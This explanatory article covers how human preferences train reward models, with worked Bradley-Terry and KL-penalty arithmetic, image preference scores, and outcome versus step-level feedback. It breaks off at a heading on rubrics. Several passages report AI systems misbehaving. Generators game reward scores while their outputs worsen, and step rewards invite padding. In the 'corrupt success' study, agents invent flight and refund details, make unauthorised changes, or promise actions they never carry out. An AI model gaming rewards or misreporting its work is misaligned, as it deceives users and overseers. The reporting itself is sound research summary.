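# Learning subjective quality standards for AI outputs from human preferences

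## How human preferences become a score that trains a model

Learning from human preferences is a way to train AI systems on tasks that have no answer key. A program can check a model's solution to an equation against the known answer, but it can't do the same for a summary, a poem, a portrait or an idea for an experiment. People who can recognize a good summary usually can't write down the rule that separates it from a mediocre one, yet a developer who wants better summaries still needs a number that goes up as they improve.

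Developers ask raters to look at a model's outputs and record which ones they find better. Raters are the people who judge AI outputs for training or testing, and many papers call them annotators or labelers. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and then trains the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its target is a standard, which means whatever someone counts as good in a kind of output, whether or not they can put it into words.

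Not everyone thinks people's choices are the best source of the standard. Some developers write it down as a rubric (a list of criteria), some consult experts, and some doubt that there is a single standard. Each of these positions builds on the method of turning choices into scores or is a reaction against it.

Learning from human preferences relies on the fact that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than producing a good one. For example, someone who could never write a decent sonnet can often pick the better of two. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert calls this one of the core intuitions for why RLHF works so well.

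### One dataset from start to finish

In the standard example, from 2020, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. People who write long posts there often add a "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), a summary of a line or two, so the team had a large stock of human-written summaries. It trained ordinary language models to imitate them, which produces a competent summariser, but one that copies careless summaries as well as careful ones.

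Next the team sampled several summaries of the same post, some written by its models and some by the post's author, and showed them to raters two at a time. OpenAI's plain-language account of the project, *learning to summarize with human feedback*, includes a post by an athletic 28-year-old who wants to take up gymnastics and wonders whether it is too late. One summary contains only that question. Another adds "given I live in San Jose CA", which makes a stray detail sound like the obstacle. A rater who prefers the first summary clicks on it, and that click becomes one entry in the preference data. The team collected roughly 65,000 entries.

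The raters were about 80 contractors. In an earlier project, raters had often given high marks to summaries that the researchers thought average, and the models trained on those marks produced average summaries too. To avoid repeating this, OpenAI paid the new raters by the hour rather than by the summary, explained its own definition of a good summary, answered questions in a shared chat room and held video calls with individual raters.

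It also measured the agreement rate, or how often two people make the same choice on the same pair. Raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Choosing at random would give 50%, so people's choices had enough in common for a model to learn from, but not every pair had a single right answer.

A model could predict a person's choice more than 73% of the time even if two people agree only 73% of the time. Suppose that for every pair of summaries, 84% of people would choose the same one. Two people picked at random would then agree 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of the time, but a model that always picks the summary most people prefer would match a randomly picked person 84% of the time.

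### From choices to a score

The third step uses the clicks to train a reward model. The developer adds a small layer to a language model. After the model processes the post and the summary, this layer converts the model's internal state into one number, the score r. To relate scores to clicks, nearly everyone uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons.

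Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, derives it from the idea that each item has a hidden positive strength p. The chance that a judge picks A over B is A's share of the two strengths, p_A / (p_A + p_B), so an item with strength 3 beats an item with strength 1 three times in four. Strengths have to stay positive, which is awkward for a neural network, so one writes each strength as e^r and lets r be any number at all. Dividing top and bottom by e^(r_A) then gives the usual form of the Bradley-Terry model:

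P(A chosen over B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model gives the plain gymnastics summary a score of 2 and the San Jose one a score of 1. The gap is 1, and sigmoid(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.73, so the model predicts that raters choose the plain summary 73% of the time. It would predict 50% for a gap of 0, 88% for a gap of 2, and 95% for a gap of 3.

Training adjusts the network so that these predictions fit the recorded choices. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

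loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

With a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose the higher-scoring summary and 1.31 if the rater chose the other one. Each choice of the lower-scoring summary pulls the two scores towards or past each other. If 100 people judged this pair and 73 of them chose the plain summary, the average loss would be lowest at a gap of almost exactly 1. Most datasets have far fewer votes on each pair, often only one, so the network has to combine what it learns from similar pairs.

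The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes neither the predictions nor the loss. The data therefore can't fix where zero lies, though they do fix the size of a unit, since doubling every score would turn that 73% into 88%. Raters only compared summaries of the same post, so each post's scores could also be shifted by a different amount without changing the predictions or the loss. A score of 4.2 therefore doesn't show that a summary is good, or that it is better than a summary scoring 3.1 for a different post. Stiennon's team set zero by convention, shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

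Giving each output a single score also assumes that preferences are consistent across pairs. If A scores 1 point higher than B, and B scores 1 point higher than C, then A must score 2 points higher than C. The model then predicts that raters will choose A over C 88% of the time, whatever they actually do when they see that pair. It also can't represent a cycle, in which people choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well, which seems about right.

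### Training on the score

In the last step, the summariser writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the summariser so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. The reward model was worth building because OpenAI repeated this step a million times and had only about 65,000 human comparisons.

The summariser doesn't train on the raw score. OpenAI subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model that training started from:

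total reward = r(post, summary) − β × log( P_new(summary | post) / P_start(summary | post) )

P_new and P_start are the probabilities that the current model and the starting model give to that summary, and β sets how heavily drift is penalised. If the current model has become ten times as likely as the starting model to write a certain summary, the penalty is 2.3β. The average of this log ratio is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, hence the name "KL penalty". The penalty is used because the reward model was trained only on the kinds of summaries that raters compared, and its scores are unreliable for summaries very different from those. If a summariser is optimised hard enough for these scores, its summaries get worse while the scores keep rising, which researchers call over-optimisation.

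The penalised problem has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out:

P_best(summary | post) = P_start(summary | post) × exp( r / β ) / Z

Z depends only on the post and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best model is therefore the starting model with its probabilities reweighted by score. With β at 1, a score gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the better summary over the worse one by 2.7. With β at 0.1, it multiplies them by about 22,000. The floating zero does no harm here because adding a constant to all the scores for one post multiplies the numerator and Z by the same factor, which cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) contains the general proof.

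That paper's main contribution was a method called direct preference optimisation. The method rearranges the solution to express the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities, puts that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. It needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning, which makes it much simpler to implement.

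OpenAI tested the finished summarisers by having raters compare their output with the original authors' TL;DRs. Raters preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries 70% of the time. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback beat a 12-billion-parameter model that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries. The models also did well on news articles, which were not used in the feedback training. Raters tended to prefer longer summaries, however, and the models wrote up to the length limit. Controlling for length reduced the larger feedback-trained model's figure from 70% to 65%. Most of the gain remained, but the result shows that a score learned from preferences can reward length as well as quality.

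OpenAI also made clear that somebody has to define the good behaviour that the method trains a model towards. For summaries, the researchers defined it themselves and used their own choices as the reference. OpenAI thought this would be the wrong approach for tasks where people disagree about what the model should do, and that members of the affected groups should help to define "good" for those tasks.

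### What other kinds of feedback record

When a rater clicks on one of two summaries, the click records only which one they preferred. It doesn't show whether the rater hesitated or how good the winner is, and Lambert notes that the chosen answer in preference data is often just better than the alternative. Some developers therefore ask for a graded choice, for instance on a five-point scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties, but reduced the answers to wins and losses before training.

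For Llama 2, Meta preserved the strength of each preference by subtracting a margin inside the loss, so that the chosen answer had to outscore the other by more when raters saw a bigger difference. If a rater gave one answer 5 and the other 2, the margin was 3. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit had shrunk as training scaled up. Lambert reports that no variant of the basic loss has become standard practice.

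Ranking several outputs yields more comparisons per sitting, because putting K outputs in order implies K(K−1)/2 pairwise choices, which is 6 for four outputs and 36 for nine. In *PALATE* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2026), a study of portrait retouching, volunteers ordered three versions of the same photograph. This took a few seconds and yielded three comparisons that can't contradict each other. Comparisons from the same ranking aren't independent evidence, however. When OpenAI built InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, from rankings of four to nine answers, it found that scattering the pairs through the training data made the reward model overfit, meaning that it learned the particular examples and did worse on new ones. OpenAI fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging them.

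Of these formats, only ratings let a rater record that both outputs are poor or that both are fine. When OpenAI's raters scored summaries from 1 to 7, they gave the model's summaries a 7 overall 45% of the time, which pairwise choices among those summaries could not have shown, however many were collected.

One rater's 5 is another's 6, and the same rater may be stricter on Friday than on Monday. *Z-Reward* (2026), which describes a reward model for generated images, addresses this inconsistency by giving raters sample images for reference. They score each image on four dimensions, such as realism and aesthetics, and have 15 to 20 samples for each step of each scale. They can then adjust the score by half points. This method still relies on comparison, since the rater judges which samples the new image most resembles.

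An edit shows exactly where an output went wrong and what would have been better. If a rater strikes out the words about San Jose, the edited and original versions also form a new preference pair, with the edited version preferred. A written critique explains why those words were a fault, in this case because the man is worried about his age and where he lives is irrelevant. It is the only format that states any part of the standard in words. However, edits and critiques take longer to produce, and a critique needs another model to interpret it before it can be used in a loss built from score differences. In 2020 OpenAI listed both among the kinds of feedback it still wanted to explore. Relative judgements remain common practice, with ratings kept as supplementary information.

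### The same method for images

The same loss can train a reward model for image generators, because the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't depend on language. A prompt replaces the post, and pictures replace the summaries. Three groups did this within a few months of each other in 2023, and they differed mainly in whose choices they used.

In *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference* (2023), Wu, Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on about 25,000 choices that people had already made in the Stable Foundation Discord channel, where users generated images and picked the ones they liked. The classifier's output, the Human Preference Score (HPS), predicted people's choices better than CLIP, a general model of how well an image matches a text. The researchers then used HPS to tune the image generator Stable Diffusion, and people liked its images more as a result.

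Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, hired raters through an annotation company and trained them with a written guide. For each of 8,878 prompts, the raters scored between four and nine images for match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, and then ranked them, which gave 136,892 pairs. The model was trained with the same loss used for text. Two raters agreed on 65.3% of pairs, and the model matched the raters' choices on 65.1% of pairs from prompts it had not seen, so it did about as well as a second rater. A model could still do better than this. By the arithmetic above, if raters agree 65% of the time, a model that always sides with the majority could score up to about 78%.

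The third group collected choices from people who wanted the images for themselves. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a free web app in which a user types a prompt, sees two images, and picks one or declares a tie. The app then replaces the losing image with a new one, and the user chooses again. The group also tried showing four images at once, and two without the option of a tie, but two with ties gave the best agreement and kept users more engaged. The group trained PickScore on more than 580,000 of these choices, made by 4,375 users. PickScore predicted held-out choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for human judges. The LAION aesthetics predictor, an older score for visual appeal, reached 56.8%, the same as random guessing under the group's rules for ties.

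Kirstain and colleagues call the PickScore result superhuman, but they qualify the term. The model guessed users' preferences better than the human judges did, but those judges were the researchers' friends and colleagues, who did not know what each user had hoped to get from the prompt. Outperforming them is a lower standard than "superhuman" suggests.

Later work has mostly added more data and stricter quality control. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) assembled 1.17 million comparisons. For most pairs, it collected 9 to 19 judgements each from raters who had first agreed with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. It also replaced the single score with a mean and a spread to represent uncertainty. *HPSv3++* (2026) added 212,000 comparisons that record faithfulness to the prompt and aesthetic quality separately, and raised accuracy on the older test set by 9.8 percentage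 points, to 86.7%. Both images in each new pair come from the same generator, which matches training, where the score must distinguish between several outputs from one model.

The largest current successor comes from Arena, a company that runs a public site where visitors vote between the outputs of two anonymous models. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to around 5 million of these votes, covering more than 100 image generators. To test how the number of votes affected the results, they trained the generator FLUX.2-dev using reward models fitted to different numbers of votes, combining the preference score with written checks. A Gemini model then compared each trained version's output with the original FLUX.2-dev's. The trained version won 54% of comparisons with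 10,000 votes, 61% with 100,000 and 64% with the full set. More votes helped, but two thirds of the improvement came from the first 100,000.

Human votes alone, however many, were not enough. After training on only the preference score, FLUX.2-dev won just 51% of comparisons with the original model, because its pictures soon stopped improving and then got worse while the score kept rising. Ban and colleagues produced their best version by adding rubrics that check each picture against the prompt and detect known ways of gaming the score. On Arena's public leaderboard, which is based on people's votes, that version scores 69 points above the original. Leaderboard points are Bradley-Terry scores in different units, and a 69-point lead predicts that voters will choose the new version's picture about 60% of the time.

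## Judging results and leaving the method to the machine

A rater who picks the better of two summaries doesn't explain how to write a good one. Some researchers think people should say what counts as good and the system should learn how to achieve it. Others think much of what people know about quality shows in how they work, including the examples they imitate, the corrections they make and the shortcuts they refuse to take. A developer who collects only verdicts on finished outputs doesn't observe these choices.

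### Separating the what from the how

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) argue for judging results. The paper, written at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, focuses on agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as moving a robot's joints or clicking through a website. They propose splitting training into two problems. A reward model learns from the user's feedback what to achieve, and the agent learns how to achieve it through reinforcement learning.

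The case rests on the assumption that, for many tasks, judging is easier than doing, in that it takes less work or fewer insights. Leike and colleagues concede that the assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer can take as much work as finding it. It holds if the user also wants an explanation, which is typically easier to evaluate than to produce.

Where the assumption holds, people can train a system to do things they can't do themselves, whereas prescribing a method tends to limit the system to what they already know. In a long task, such as a Go game of a hundred moves, it is hard to tell which actions led to success. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. When users demonstrate a task or rate each action, they have to solve this problem themselves, and the system learns their solution, including any mistakes. Leike and colleagues argue that systems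 trained this way don't usually get far beyond human skill. If users judge only outcomes, the learning algorithm has to solve the problem, and it may find something that no user would have suggested. Leike and colleagues give the example of move 37 in a 2016 match played by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. No human would have recommended the move, and a teacher rating each move would probably have marked it as a mistake, but it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour.

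The same freedom lets a system find bad solutions, such as exploiting a bug in the simulator it trains in, so a lot depends on whether the reward model can distinguish a brilliant solution from a degenerate one. Leike and colleagues assume that it can learn the user's intentions accurately enough, but acknowledge that they might be wrong. A user who has some idea of how to do the task can still give extra reward for behaviour that heads in that direction, a technique called reward shaping. But they want to avoid a system that can only be as good as the user's advice.

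### Teaching a simulated robot to backflip

The best-known illustration, published a year before the argument, is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips. The researchers had no formula for a good backflip, and a person can't easily demonstrate one with a body so unlike their own. They watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the clip that came closer to what they wanted. They trained a reward model on these choices using the Bradley-Terry formula, scoring each clip as the sum of the predicted rewards for its individual moments. Hopper trained on the predicted reward while the researchers continued to judge new clips.

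After 900 comparisons, Hopper could do a backflip, land upright and do it again. The judging took less than an hour, or under four seconds per comparison. The researchers also used 800 comparisons to teach a two-legged robot to run on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach an agent in the driving game Enduro to keep level with other cars.

The researchers themselves were the judges in all three cases. The backflip therefore shows that people can teach what they can't demonstrate, but not that someone outside the research team could have taught it. For more ordinary tasks, Christiano and colleagues used contractors, who received a description of a sentence or two. On a set of simulated robotics tasks, about 700 human comparisons usually worked almost as well as the same number generated from the task's true reward.

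In two tasks, the human feedback also guided the agent's method, and this reward shaping helped. For a robot called Ant, the researchers asked contractors to prefer clips in which it was "standing upright", and their feedback worked much better than comparisons generated automatically from the true reward. In the normal version of Enduro, where the aim is to overtake, contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing a car. The agent they trained did better than one that learned from the game's own score with a comparable algorithm, because random driving rarely overtakes anything and so rarely earns points.

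People also had to keep judging the agent's behavior throughout training. When the team collected all its comparisons at the start of training on the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. The early clips didn't show this behavior, so nobody could have objected to it. People don't have to specify the method, but they still have to look at the methods the machine comes up with.

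The result of a backflip is itself a movement, so the researchers compared clips of Hopper in motion. A photograph of it standing upright after landing would have shown them very little. In *Preference Transformer* (2023), Hopper learned a harder version, rotating more than once per jump, from 300 human comparisons. A reward model that scored each moment separately failed because no single moment of a jump shows how many rotations came before it, while one that took account of the history succeeded. How much a reward model can learn about method depends on how much of the work the raters and the model see.

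### What demonstrations add

The strongest evidence for demonstrations comes from prose, even though good prose looks like an ideal case for judging results. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers to imitate 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. The writers had, or were studying for, a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) degree from leading American creative writing programmes. Each prompt contained 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the passage should contain. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same prompts.

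The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one, and trained the model to write the excerpt from the description. They did not train the models on the passages that the human writers had been asked to emulate.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and machine passages without knowing which was which. Chakrabarty and colleagues reported the results as odds ratios, where a value above 1 means that readers favoured the machine. In a choice between two passages, this odds ratio is the square of the ordinary odds, so it makes a preference look stronger than the percentage of choices does. If readers choose the machine's passage 74% of the time, the odds are 0.74 / 0.26 = 2.85, and the odds ratio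 is about 8. The table gives the approximate winning share in brackets.

| Readers | Judged on | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA writers | Faithfulness to the author's style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| MFA writers | Writing quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers | Faithfulness to the author's style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers | Writing quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

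Fine-tuning reversed the experts' verdict on both questions. The two columns aren't perfectly comparable, because the first covers 50 authors and three models and the second covers 30 authors and one model. But the change also appears author by author. For the typical author, fine-tuning raised the machine's share of wins by 34 percentage points on style and 13 on quality. The sample of machine writing is small, since each fine-tuned model contributed one passage.

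The prompted models already had 20 excerpts and a description of the style, so training on the books taught the models something the prompts had not. Fine-tuning may have helped partly by removing bad writing habits. An AI-text detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and the more detectable a prompted passage was, the less the experts had tended to like it. Clichés accounted for about a sixth of that effect before fine-tuning and almost none of it afterwards. Results were no better for authors with more books to train on, which would make sense if a moderate amount of real prose is enough to stop a chatbot from using stock phrases.

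The study doesn't contradict the claim that imitation limits a system to its teacher's skill. The fine-tuned models beat trained writers, but their teachers were the prize-winning authors, and nobody asked readers whether the models wrote better than Han Kang. Training a model on the experts' choices might also have removed the clichés, but Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't try it. They do show that examples can supply what a careful description leaves out, and that a developer with access to excellent examples would be foolish to ignore them.

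### Edits and sketches

Interface design allows a more direct comparison between choosing a preferred output and giving richer feedback. In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025) recruited 21 professional designers at Apple, with between 2 and more than 30 years of experience. The designers spent ten and a half minutes giving each of four kinds of feedback on web pages written by a language model. They picked the better of two pages, wrote comments on a page, drew boxes on a page with a note attached to each, and revised a page in a design program.

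Wu and colleagues turned all the feedback into preference pairs. A revised page counted as better than the original. For comments and sketches, a language model rewrote the page's code to follow the designer's notes, and the rewritten page counted as better. Six members of the research team, who didn't know the designers' preferences, picked the page that was better in their view from each of a sample of pairs. Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each kind of feedback and used each one to tune Qwen2.5-Coder, the model that had written the pages.

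| Feedback | Pages or pairs judged | Researchers agreed with the designer | Effect on the tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices between two pages | 1,063 | 49.2% | Slightly worse than before; lowest of all |
| Written comments | 152 | 57.3% | Little or no improvement |
| Sketches with notes | 181 | 63.6% | Largest improvement |
| Direct revisions | 64 | 76.1% | Improvement |

Choices were by far the fastest to collect, at nearly five a minute, but the extra volume didn't help. A revision took about three and a half minutes. When two pages were similar in quality, the researchers agreed with the designers' choices about as often as they would have by chance. Sketches probably did better than revisions because there were almost three times as many of them.

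The agreement figures somewhat overstate the advantage of revisions, because a page that a professional has just spent several minutes improving ought to look better than the original. The choices, by contrast, were between pages that a filter had already selected as the best 8 of 32. The comparison of tuned models is fairer, but it rests on 405 judgements by the same six researchers, or about 27 for each pair of models. A second round of tests gives some reassurance, because the reward model trained on 181 sketches also improved two newer or smaller models. One of these, Qwen3-Coder, then beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 in the researchers' blind comparisons.

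Wu and colleagues have a good explanation for why choices did so badly. A designer who ranks two pages can only choose between designs the model already produces, which may not include an excellent one. Suppose a checkout page hides the total price. One designer might highlight it in colour and another move it to an emptier part of the page. Both versions improve on the original, so both can go into the training data without contradicting each other. If the designers had to choose between two pages that both hid the price, neither choice would record what was wrong.

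The study counts against relying on choices alone, but it weakens the what-versus-how argument less than it first seems to. The designers showed what a better page would look like without touching the code, and the model still had to learn how to write one. This supports letting people describe results in as much detail as they can.

### Feedback on each step

In mathematics, the method is the chain of reasoning that leads to the answer. A program can check the answer, but in the early 2020s researchers relied on people to check the steps. Researchers call feedback on the answer "outcome supervision" and feedback on the steps "process supervision".

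*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on final answers with feedback on reasoning steps, using primary-school word problems at DeepMind. Error rates on final answers were nearly equal, at 23.5% for a model trained only on whether its answers were right and 22.3% for a model trained to imitate worked solutions written by people. The reasoning differed more. When the final answer was right, the best model trained purely on final answers still made at least one reasoning mistake 12.4% of the time, compared with 3.8% for the best model with step-level feedback. A pupil who wants to learn from the solution, and not just get the answer, is therefore much better off with step-level feedback.

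Uesato and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that a model can learn a good deal about the steps of a solution from labels on outcomes alone. They trained a reward model to predict only whether a solution would end in the right answer, and its scores matched people's verdicts on individual steps better than they matched the labels it was trained on. Training a model against those scores, rather than directly on right and wrong answers, reduced the rate of reasoning mistakes to 5.5%.

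A year later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found more favourable results for step-level feedback. The OpenAI study used a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. Raters marked steps as correct, incorrect or neutral, producing 800,000 labels across 75,000 solutions. The reward model learned to predict the probability that each step was correct, and a solution's score was the product of these probabilities. A single bad step could therefore lower the score sharply. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.60, and lowering one of them to 0.2 reduces it to 0.13.

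To test the reward models, Lightman and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem and had each reward model pick one. On new exam questions in maths and science, the model trained on steps picked a correct answer 72.9% of the time and the model trained on outcomes 63.8%. Because the two models had different training data, the team also ran a smaller experiment in which only the type of supervision differed, and step-level supervision gave better results at every amount of data. All these tests involved choosing between existing solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train a model to produce better ones.

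By 2026, step-level feedback had become a supplement to outcome rewards, and much of it no longer came from people. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the trade-off between the two. Checking the final answer is easy when a program can do it, but a wrong answer doesn't show where the reasoning failed. Step-level rewards do show this, but they are harder to collect and, if badly specified, easier to exploit. *VeriGate* (2026) frames the problem as adding step-level rewards without losing the reliability of checking the answer, because a reward model for steps is a learned approximation that can be biased or gamed.

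One way to replace human labels is to continue a solution many times from a given step and count how often it ends in the right answer. This takes a lot of computing, and a bad step sometimes leads to a right answer anyway. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, found a method that needs less computing and resembles what Uesato and colleagues had noticed. Their model reads a solution, labels every step and then predicts whether the final answer is right. It is rewarded only for the final prediction, but it learns to check the steps carefully because doing so helps it predict the answer. A small model became good at finding mistakes after training on just 3,200 solutions without labels on individual steps. The method works only as long as checking the steps helps to predict the outcome.

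Labels on steps are still useful. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a reward model trained only on outcomes was almost as good at choosing between finished solutions as one trained on both outcomes and steps, but it did 9.6% worse on a test of finding the mistake in a solution. Training on both worked best overall.

Rewarding individual steps may matter more for agents, which can take dozens of actions before anyone knows whether they have succeeded. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) reports that a data analysis agent did better with step-level rewards than with outcome rewards alone, reaching 78.7% on one benchmark and 64.8% on another. With outcome rewards alone, the agent stopped trying different approaches after about 200 training steps, and its reward stopped rising.

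Judging a single action is harder than judging a line of algebra, however. Whether an agent was right to open a file may depend on what it finds there, so developers often have to estimate an action's value from the eventual outcome. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing learned judges with a program that checks each step against a declared specification, such as the type of data the step should return. These checks need no human labels, but they can only cover what someone has formally specified.

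Any step-level reward carries the risk that a system will collect it instead of doing the task. If each correct step earns a point, a twenty-step solution earns more than an equally good five-step one, and the model learns to pad. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states exactly when step rewards are safe. At every point in the task, each action with the highest expected total of step rewards must also have the best expected final outcome. The condition fails if two actions tie for the highest total and only one leads to the best outcome, because the system may choose the other.

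If the final outcome earns a reward too, there is a safe way to add step rewards to it, called potential-based shaping. One gives each stage of the work a value Φ for how promising it looks, and rewards each step by the change:

step reward = Φ(after the step) − Φ(before the step)

When these step rewards are added up over a whole attempt, the intermediate values cancel and leave Φ(end) − Φ(start). (If later rewards are discounted, the formula needs a small correction.) If Φ is 0 for every ending, all attempts from the same starting point get the same total from their steps, however long they are, so step rewards alone can't distinguish good attempts from bad ones. When added to the outcome reward, they can guide the system along the way while the outcome still determines which attempt scores best. This is the mathematical version of the hints that Leike and colleagues allowed.

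### Right results by the wrong route

Hints of that kind don't change how outcomes are ranked, which is appropriate if the method is only a means to an end. But sometimes people care about the method itself. An airline doesn't want an agent to change a booking without the required authorisation, even if the customer ends up on the right flight.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), of the travel technology company Amadeus, call such a case a "corrupt success" in *Beyond Task Completion*. They tested three models from 2025 on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. τ-bench scores a task largely by whether the database ends up in the right state. Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 read the full transcripts and apply six further checks. Four checks on procedure covered whether the agent followed company policy, described that policy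 accurately, did what it claimed to have done and reported prices and other data correctly. Two checks on service covered whether it respected the customer's wishes and answered every question. An attempt counted as a success only if it passed both the benchmark and all six checks.

Between 27% and 78% of the original successes failed at least one check. In the online shop, GPT-5's success rate fell from 79% to 58%, Kimi-K2-Thinking's from 61% to 27% and Mistral-Large-3's from 68% to 16%. Mistral scored higher than Kimi on results alone but lower once procedure counted. Mistral's most common fault on airline tasks was misreporting data, including getting refunds wrong and inventing flight details. GPT-5 sometimes promised to do something, got the customer's confirmation and then didn't do it.

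GPT-5 judged its own transcripts along with the others, but the researchers read all 131 airline cases it flagged and confirmed about 94% of them. This doesn't rule out violations that GPT-5 missed, so the true rates could be higher. A fairer complaint is that the score treats all violations as equally bad. An unanswered question disqualifies an attempt just as an unauthorised change does, though leaving a question unanswered isn't really a matter of procedure.

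Someone who favours judging results could reply that the benchmark defined the result too narrowly. A customer who is told an invented refund rule is worse off even if the database is correct, and a better measure of outcomes would count that harm. This reply covers many of the cases, but not the unauthorised change that happens to please everyone. An airline would still forbid that change, because the next one might not turn out as well.

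### When naming a method gets in the way

A case study from neuroscience suggests the opposite. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) had coding agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 analyse experiments on fruit flies. The analysis has seven stages, from tracking flies in a video to testing whether stimulating certain neurons changes how the flies walk. Scientists who need software for this kind of analysis care much more about whether it is correct and handles new data than about how it works inside.

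Horstmann and colleagues wrote their first prompts with domain experts, who tended to include their own choice of algorithm. For the stage that divides a fly's walk into steps, the prompt mentioned the expert's technique of setting a threshold for each leg, and the agents stuck to similar methods. The researchers concluded that describing an algorithm instead of the problem turns a task into rote implementation. After they removed the suggestion, the agents tried a wider range of solutions, including some that learned from data. However, only 2 of 12 attempts at this stage met the standard in the final tests, and the researchers give no scores for the earlier prompt for comparison.

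Telling the agents how the researchers would judge the result was more clearly useful. For the stage that locates 21 points on each fly's body, the first prompt gave no criterion, and the solutions tended to be poor. The researchers then added the error measure and the target, and the agents began to check their own work against them. After that, most attempts at this stage passed, and several matched or beat the scientists' own software. Leike and colleagues had recommended this division of labour, in which people supply the goal and the machine finds the method.

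This approach failed where the agents had no measure of success. When tracking whole flies through a video, they had to decide for themselves what a good result looked like, as a scientist would by watching the video with the tracks drawn over it. None of the 12 attempts passed. In six of the eight attempts the researchers examined in detail, the agent submitted a worse version than one it had produced earlier. The task is also hard in itself, so the lack of a measure probably isn't the only reason the attempts failed.

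Vague instructions also caused trouble. When the prompt for a statistical test didn't say what counted as one sample, agents pooled the data in different ways, some of them valid, and got different answers. That sort of detail is part of the question, even though it looks like method. By contrast, breaking the job into seven described stages made little difference to the final result. Agents failed the last stage every time, with or without the breakdown.

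### When the method is part of the standard

Judging results works best when people can see everything they care about in the result. This is true of a portrait, a backflip and a program for tracking flies, provided the judges look closely enough or have a good measure. Prescribing a method for such tasks gains little and may rule out a better one.

Demonstrations and edits are worth the effort when a model rarely or never produces the kind of output people want. If readers only choose between two clichéd passages, the model won't learn what an uncliched one sounds like, at least not quickly. Step-level feedback is useful in long tasks, where success is too rare or comes too late to learn from. Developers can use either approach and still rely on judging results, by starting a system with examples and hints and then training it on outcomes.

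In other tasks, people also care how the work is done. A maths tutor has to reason correctly as well as reach the right answer, and a customer service agent has to get permission before it acts. "What to achieve" can include such requirements. Leike and colleagues define a reward over the whole history of what a system does, and the raters in the backflip experiment judged movements from start to finish. A developer can therefore keep the division of labour and still care about procedure, as long as whoever or whatever judges the work has information about how the system did it.

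The developer then has to decide which parts of the procedure matter. If every departure from normal practice counts as a fault, so will good but unconventional choices like AlphaGo's move 37. Cao and colleagues could decide which parts mattered because the airline and the shop had written policies. They left out the unwritten norms that experts follow, and suggested that models might learn these from demonstrations or preferences. Short stories and research ideas have no such policies, so anyone who wants explicit criteria for judging them has to write the criteria first.

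## Writing the standard down as rubrics

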